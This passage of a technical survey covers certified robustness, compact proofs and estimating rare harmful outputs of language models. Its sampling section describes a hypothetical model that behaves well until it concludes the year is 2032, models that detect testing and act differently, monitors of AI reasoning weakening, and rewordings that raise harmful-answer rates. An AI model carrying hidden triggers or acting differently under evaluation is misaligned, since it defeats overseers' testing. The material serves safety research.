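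Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a real network, so people estimate them by running the original classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If it gives all 1,000 of 1,000 copies the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that the probability is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. At this confidence level, the procedure issues a false certificate for at most one input in a thousand in the long run. A bound from abstract interpretation can be wrong only because of programming or rounding errors.

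On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of images kept the correct label under all disturbances shorter than 0.5. No other certified defence was feasible on images of that size at the time. But 0.5 is a small distance. A disturbance of that length can change one colour value by half its range, but if it is spread equally over all 150,528 values in an image, each changes by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

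The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original may still change its label after a much smaller disturbance. Each smoothed prediction requires running the network many times, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time this takes the method's main weakness. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probability but obscures the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

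A certificate of this kind shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to measure the strength of attacks, by certifying a region around a misclassified input where the smoothed classifier always gives the wrong label.

### Compact proofs

The methods above usually prove something about the neighbourhood of one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs, and uses an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proofs. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps the program takes.

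Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They studied one model and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Measurements on the other models fit this explanation.

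The simplest proof is to run the model on all 17 million possible inputs. A shorter one relies on attention being a weighted average, which means a mixture of distracting numbers is never worse than repetitions of the most harmful one. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because it checks combinations of three numbers.

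Sub-cubic proofs rely more on the explanation. Attention to a number depends mainly on its size, so the proof can group all sufficiently small distractors and assume the worst effect any of them could have. If the model is still right under that assumption, the proof counts every case in the group as correct. Otherwise it counts all of them as errors.

| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Average proved accuracy |
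|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the adjustment for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how much the proved accuracy depends on keeping track of relationships between quantities. The sub-cubic proofs often need the lowest value of a sum of two parts that depend on the same number. Minimising each part separately may use a different value of that number for each, which loses information in the same way as the interval calculation for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Moving the number's average effect from one part to the other recovers much of the loss and doubles the proved accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

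The bounds were also tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, a single pattern would account for the whole table of attention scores. In the trained models, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models where this ratio was higher.

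### Errors that have no structure

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing each matrix with its strongest pattern before multiplying would take less computation. The parts left over are small, but nobody knew how they combine, so the proof had to cover the case where they reinforce each other at every step. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

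A sound bound can be much larger than the typical error. If 10,000 errors are each either 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their total typically has a magnitude of about 1. Without a proof that the signs roughly balance, a sound bound has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and using heuristic arguments about what is typical. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, is developing this approach.

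Researchers have since tried compact proofs on other tasks and had similar trouble. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that each hidden unit in effect contributes a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles' total area approximates an integral proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies. The integral is largest when c is the correct answer. Since the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far the total area can be from the integral.

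This calculation takes time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The proved limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, but the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute much of the difference to rectangles that overlap in one place and leave gaps nearby. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

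Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, had more success with networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it once is enough to find the correct answer's lead over every other answer on all inputs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is greater than this limit, the real network must also be correct.

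This approach proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks Wu and colleagues trained, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. It proved nothing for roughly half. When they inspected the failures, they found gaps in their understanding, because many of those networks did not work as the explanation described.

All these proofs took a lot of manual work because people had to write a new one for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct them from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time. If a layer can magnify differences in its input by up to a factor of K, the bound after the layer is K times the bound before it, plus the new error the layer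 adds. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the bound passes 10 after ten layers.

For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of each unit's activity from 30% to 60%, while the crosscoder's description stayed almost as accurate. This makes the proof's assumptions more realistic, but the overall bound is still not useful.

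In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) nevertheless regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, because the proofs take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good. A better explanation should allow a tighter bound, a shorter proof, or both. Evidence from small networks supports this, but nobody has shown that the method can rank explanations of a large language model, since it does not yet give informative bounds for models of that size.

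### When a bound fails

A successful sound bound proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has thought of. If the bound fails to prove the property, either the property is false or the bound is too loose. Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about explanations. When they turned an earlier explanation of their networks into a proof, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network, but they still credit that explanation with correct observations about individual units.

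Showing that a network is unsafe requires a counterexample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* searches for counterexamples and calculates sound bounds on the same systems. It studies sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal numbers into a list of readable features and then reconstruct the numbers from those features. For each layer of GPT-2, the search gives a lower bound on the worst reconstruction error that synonym substitutions can cause, and a verifier proves an upper bound. Both bounds rise in later layers, so the autoencoders do become less accurate there, and the increase is not just a result of loose upper bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved upper bound by about 90%.

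These guarantees also depend on how the researchers chose the set. Their verifier cannot yet trace all the synonyms through the whole model, so at each layer they use the smallest convex set containing the activations from a collection of altered sentences. As with the boxes used for the sentence classifiers, a paraphrase not in that collection may fall outside the set.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* has a similar limitation. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. On 60 test sentences, the new method certified that one head's main target stayed the same under tiny changes to the numbers representing the text, but it could certify the other head on only one sentence. The second head may be less stable, or the bound may be looser for it. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies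 it by a safety factor. This does not prove a bound, although the paper calls these results sound too. The changes in the first-layer test were at most 0.0005, and the paper estimates that changes two to four times as large are still only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Each first-layer certificate therefore covers no sentence except the original.

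## What does testing on samples establish about rare behaviour?

Nobody can yet prove useful limits on what a large language model will write, so developers mostly rely on testing. They run the model on a sample of inputs, count the failures, and expect a similar failure rate in use. Elementary statistics gives the margin of error for this estimate.

### The error of a sample average

Suppose N independent runs each produce a number with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent numbers add up, so their total has variance Nσ². Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², leaving σ²/N. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√N. For the XOR network on the unit square, σ is about 0.236, so a hundred draws give the error of 0.024 quoted earlier.

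The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. If σ is the same, a thousand tests measure the average output of a trillion-parameter network as accurately as that of a nine-parameter network, although each test of the larger network takes far more computation. Sampling also requires no theory of how the network works and no access to its weights.

Rare failure rates are harder to measure because the error must be small relative to a tiny probability. If each run fails with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or about √p when p is small. The typical error is then 1/√(Np) as a fraction of p, where Np is the expected number of failures in N runs. This is about 10% with 100 expected failures and about 50% with four. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% would take 100 million runs.

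### When every test passes

If a network fails on each run with probability p, the probability that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when Np is about 3. If p were above 3/N, all N runs would pass less than 5% of the time, so when they do all pass, 3/N is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

After a million clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million. A system with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Lowering the limit to one expected failure per billion uses would take three billion clean tests. The true rate may be far below the limit, but a clean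 result cannot show how far. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a clean result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### What the 3/N rule assumes

The rule applies only to independent tests. If a developer asks 1,000 questions 1,000 times each, the million clean answers come from only 1,000 independent questions. Up to 0.3% of questions might therefore be dangerous, compared with up to 0.0003% if all million questions had been independent.

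The test also has to resemble how the model will be used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers also sampled 10,000 answers to each request with tokens chosen partly at random, as chatbots usually choose them, and 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

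Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For the model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated this probability at about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The second was the highest estimate among 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack. Attackers will keep changing their requests until something works, so their requests will not resemble a random sample of earlier ones.

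A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves differently when its input looks like a test, more tests of the same kind only improve the estimate of how it behaves in tests.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot get right, such as the president's name, so that a few of the inputs are convincing, but those few might be far too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

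Finally, a human or automated judge has to recognise the failures. If the judge misses half of them at random, a million clean tests allow a failure rate of up to six in a million instead of three. Judges can also raise false alarms. If one answer in a million is a real failure, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and acknowledge that these make mistakes. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that its judge does not detect, and no simple correction would allow for that. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that this problem is growing. AISI tests models before their release, and its results indicate that several of the properties that help monitors catch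 an AI system are weakening. These monitors are typically AI models that review the system's actions and written reasoning.

### Importance sampling

Testers can measure rarer failures with the same number of runs if they know roughly where to look. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution, then

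failure probability = average over draws from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the XOR network fails when its output is below 0.001. On the unit square this happens only in two triangles, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a total area of one millionth. Instead of sampling the whole unit square, we can draw inputs from two squares with sides of 0.01 at those corners. These squares cover 0.0002 of the unit square, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. One draw in 200 fails, and 10,000 draws give about 50 failures. The estimate is (50/10,000) × 0.0002, or one in a million, with an error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need 50 million draws to be as accurate.

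The method can also give a wrong estimate without warning. Someone who knew only about the corner at (0, 0) would get half the true probability, and the estimate would look as precise as a correct one.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate the probability that the model would give a particular token the highest score as the next token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or Spanish words. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and they measured these with 4.3 billion runs for each model and distribution. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no case where the particular token scored highest.

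They tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it tends to raise the target token's score. It treats every position separately, so it can miss tokens that affect the score only in combination. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

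The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The better of its two versions records the network's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits the activations for each input into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This argument is heuristic because it treats the uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. For example, if z is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z².

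Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and the better kind of extrapolation clearly beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling with a random walk did best on larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on combinations of tokens.

However, the ranking depends on how errors are scored. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison without this adjustment, using a measure that stays finite at zero. They also added a method that works on activations instead of text and reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, much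 as six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance together have a one-in-a-million chance.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat importance sampling on the one-layer and four-layer models. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new method when underestimates counted much more heavily. A safety tester might reasonably prefer that bias. The new method also has to assume a shape for the distribution of activations, and it may count activations that no text would produce. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, where 4.3 billion runs give only about four hits and an error of 48%.

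Wu and Hilton had another reason not to abandon activation extrapolation. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the chosen output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Similarly, a model might have a trigger that is too hard to find but whose probability can still be estimated.

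### Rare answers from chat models

The small transformers always chose the token with the highest score, so the only randomness was in the input. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the question and estimated how often a chat model's random answers would be harmful. They sampled answers from a copy of the model that they had made more likely to answer harmfully by adding a vector to its internal activations. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

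The paper's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But the ordinary samples contained only 10,000 answers per question, so they cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as the paper's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹².

Liu and colleagues sample from the unaltered model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting how much each answer counts so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but good grouping makes it less variable. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of continuing a story in a toxic way.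 Liu and colleagues allowed each method 14,336 samples and repeated the test 40 times. The figure for ordinary sampling in the table comes from the error formula above.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Liu and colleagues, grouping by toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
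| Liu and colleagues, grouping by internal activations, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The best version needs about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, a modest gain. The error in a single run is still typically larger than the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their average is close to the reference value, but that value is based on only about 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter.

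Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. When they widened the definition of toxicity and reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58%, while their own versions had errors of 1% to 14%. A copy altered to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more general framework that biases sampling towards unusual values of any quantity researchers choose to measure.

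### From the worst queries to deployment scale

All these methods estimate the probability of failure for a given question or distribution of inputs. A developer also needs to know the highest probability of failure among the millions of questions that users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by measuring the probability of failure for each test question and extrapolating from the highest values.

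Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the negative base-10 logarithm of the highest failure probability by about the same factor. Suppose the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The highest probability should then be about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 questions and about 1.7% among 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test.

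This forecasting method was tested on Claude models with questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 questions, based on 900 questions, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. The probability of any harmful answer is more relevant but takes much more sampling to estimate.

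Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling to estimate that probability. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to forecast the worst cases in the rest, and found the forecasts reliable. But the requests were rewordings of only 309 originals, so nearly every original would have had versions in both parts. The result is therefore little evidence that the forecasts would be reliable for requests on new subjects.

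Jones and colleagues assume that questions in use come from the same distribution as the test questions, and checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Their method also works only if the risk rises smoothly towards the worst questions. Hilton's model that is triggered in 2032 might show no such trend, since its failure probability could be practically zero on every test question and close to one after the trigger.

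Hilton hopes that analysing the weights would reveal such a trigger. For example, three units might each respond to a different sign that the year is 2032. An algorithm could detect that the model would misbehave if all three were active, even if nobody had found an input that activates them all. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, conjectures that estimates based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

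## Can average behaviour be computed from the weights without running the network?

Researchers can already compute the approximate average behaviour of wide networks with random weights without running them, sometimes with far less computation than sampling takes. Doing this for trained networks is much harder.

The methods assume that two quantities are independent unless there is evidence that they are related, so they estimate the average of the product as the product of the averages. Christiano, Neyman and Xu named this the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For example, half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 and a third are divisible by 3, so we might guess that 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of them are divisible by both, which is correct. The same guess for 2 and 4 gives 1/8, but the right answer is 1/4, because every multiple of 4 is also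 a multiple of 2. The estimate is heuristic, so we revise it when we learn of such a connection.

Heuristic arguments can give useful estimates where proofs do not. For instance, nobody could prove that the many small errors in the compact proofs cancel, but we can estimate how much they cancel by presuming that their signs are independent.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, developers build a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is dangerous. An analysis of the detector and the model shows that the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities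 separately, a million for each condition. That estimate would be rough, since each condition would turn up about once. With 300 million inputs, the typical error in the estimated probability of a catastrophe would be about 17%.

This saving depends on the conditions being independent. If a common cause makes all three hold together once in 10¹² inputs, each condition is still about as rare as before, but a catastrophe is a million times as likely as estimated. Three million random inputs would almost certainly include no such case, so sampling would not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs. In Hilton's imaginary model, three units respond to different signs that the year is 2032. These signs might be independent in today's text, but in 2032 they would all appear together.

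### Following a distribution through a network

Cumulant propagation applies the same kind of reasoning to every layer of a network. It describes the whole input distribution by its cumulants and estimates how each layer changes them, without running individual inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

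A network with two hidden units in its first layer is enough to show the steps. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer calculates

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

and applies a ReLU to each, giving h₁ and h₂. The second layer has a single unit, and the network's output is y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The matrix step is exact. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0. The variance of z₁ is 1, and the variance of z₂ is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because x₁ contributes to both. For any layer, if μ is the list of input means, Σ the table of input variances and covariances, and W the table of weights, the outputs of the matrix step have means Wμ and variances and covariances WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

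The next step is the ReLU. If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. The average of its square is σ²/2, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and they contribute half of the average of z², which is σ². With σ = 1, h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341.

We can approximate the covariance of the two ReLU outputs from the average slope of each ReLU. The slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and each unit is on half the time, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying the input covariance by both average slopes gives 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15. The true value is 0.180.

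Finally, h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382, so its standard deviation is 0.618. If we treat it as Gaussian, the average output is 0.618 × 0.399 = 0.246. The true average is 0.178.

| What the calculation includes | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
| Approximate covariance as well | 0.246 |
| Exact covariance instead | 0.227 |
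| Exact covariance and fourth-order cumulant | 0.206 |
| True average | 0.178 |

The estimate improves at every step because the calculation drops one false assumption after another. Ignoring the covariance amounts to presuming that h₁ and h₂ are unrelated. Even with the exact covariance, the calculation still treats h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian, although it is exactly 0 about 35% of the time, whenever both units are off. The fourth-order cumulant corrects part of that error. (The third-order one is zero here, by symmetry.)

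Sampling would be the better method for a network this small. An average over 28 random inputs typically has an error of 0.068, the same error as the estimate that uses approximate covariance. But the approximations improve with width. Each unit in a wide layer adds up many weakly related terms, so their sum is close to Gaussian. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n.

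The method carries higher-order cumulants through an activation function using a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials suited to a Gaussian with a given mean and variance. For the covariance of two units, the average-slope rule is the first term of the expansion. Later terms contain the square, cube and higher powers of the covariance before the activation, and these shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A unit's own variance does not shrink with width, so the method calculates it separately, using the exact formula for a Gaussian. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation and a related adjustment in their paper on wide random MLPs, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

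The full method tracks cumulants up to some order K, and its mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. The computation required rises steeply with K, because a layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and nearly 17 million third-order ones. From the third order upwards, storing the cumulants in compressed form reduces computation by a factor of about n.

### Random networks

Running one input through an n-by-n layer takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so it takes about n²/ε² operations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in about n/ε² operations. For a width of 1,000 and an error of 0.001, that is a billion operations per layer instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

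The theorem covers networks with independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. It assumes that the depth stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation functions are polynomials. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues think they could remove the restriction to polynomials. The target error must also be at most about 1/n. For larger errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling up to a constant factor.

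Their experiments did use ReLU. For each network, they found the true averages by running about 17 billion random inputs, then compared how many arithmetic operations each method needed to reach a given squared error. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than random sampling. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and sometimes above 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, reduced the operations by a factor of 10 at most.

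With eight hidden layers, the method was worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Each layer adds approximation error, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. In the current program, small steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time, so operation counts alone are not enough to compare the method's speed with that of sampling.

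Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a unit's input exceeds 3, which made the average output the probability of passing the test. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million, and remained better than every alternative they tried down to about two in a hundred million. It works at these probabilities because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution, including the tail, without needing a sample from the tail.

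The Alignment Research Center has found mechanistic methods for a few other random problems. One problem is estimating what fraction of all directions lie on the positive side of all k randomly placed planes. The algorithm considers one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the answer so far, because it can calculate the average of a polynomial exactly. Similar methods work for estimating what proportion of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. The Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they use the same weights at every step, which makes regular patterns more likely to arise by chance.

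### A public contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the company AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. Under AIcrowd's rules, a program's score was its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it used, and lower scores were better. Fractions below one half counted as one half. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

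However, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was large enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

One Phase 1 write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes spending most of the effort on an analytic estimator, which turned out to be "the wrong branch". The entrants had thought it was beating sampling because they misread a table in the starter kit. They then sampled in a way that matched known statistics of the distribution, which was 2.2 times better than the contest's plain sampling benchmark for the same computation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes another entry, which runs every network on the same fixed set of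 points on a sphere instead of on random inputs. The points are chosen so that averaging any polynomial of degree five or less over them gives its exact average over the sphere. This entry scored 4.2 times better than the benchmark.

These write-ups may not be typical of the leading entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one participant who looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Prizes for the best score gave people a reason to keep their methods secret.

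For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the earlier experiment with four layers of 256 units. If the squared error does grow as (L/n)ᴷ, the change cuts the expected squared error for K = 2 by a factor of 64. The organisers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

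Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and an entrant's question on the forum gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. Write-ups from August are too early to show whether mechanistic methods won, but one suggests that they work well in combination with sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that averages two estimates, with 75% weight on a form of covariance propagation and 25% on a form of sampling. It improved on its baseline by about 25% and used 9% of the computing budget. Averaging helps because the two methods make different errors. Propagation errs because activations are not really Gaussian, while sampling errs because of random variation in the samples.

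The contest's score could not distinguish new ideas from skilful engineering, so the Alignment Research Center offered separate awards. It explained in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. That preference makes sense because the Center wants to learn about mechanistic estimation, but it means the awards cannot show that mechanistic methods are better. The score was the fairer test, and in Phase 1 sampling methods scored better, at least for networks much deeper than the theory covers.

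### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network, random or not, has an explanation of its structure that would let a mechanistic method estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling, in about the same time. This is the center's main conjecture, called the matching sampling principle.

To state it more exactly, let M be an architecture and θ its parameters. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. Let π be an explanation, and let G be an estimator that receives θ, π, c and a tolerance ε. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, with which G satisfies three conditions for every ε:

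1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is no greater than that of sampling, on average over random contexts:

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

3. G is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the familiar σ²/N, with N = 1/ε² samples.

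The context prevents a form of cheating. In the Center's first version, the estimator only had to give one number, the network's average output. An "explanation" could contain that number, and the estimator could repeat it without analysing anything. With contexts, G must give a separate answer for every possible c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many to fit in an explanation about as long as the parameter list. An explanation that works for most contexts therefore has to describe something general about the network.

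The Center illustrates why one might expect such explanations to exist with a logic circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument suggests an average output of 0.5, but 10,000 samples show that it is closer to 0.49. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so something about the circuit must account for it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit are correlated because they use the same input bits, and an explanation can describe this correlation. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case there is no deeper reason for the percentage, but an explanation can identify the 10 bits that matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations.

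This second case also shows why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. If there is time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume that the other half average 0.5. Its typical error is then about 0.011, a modest improvement on the 0.022 for 512 random samples. The Center hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

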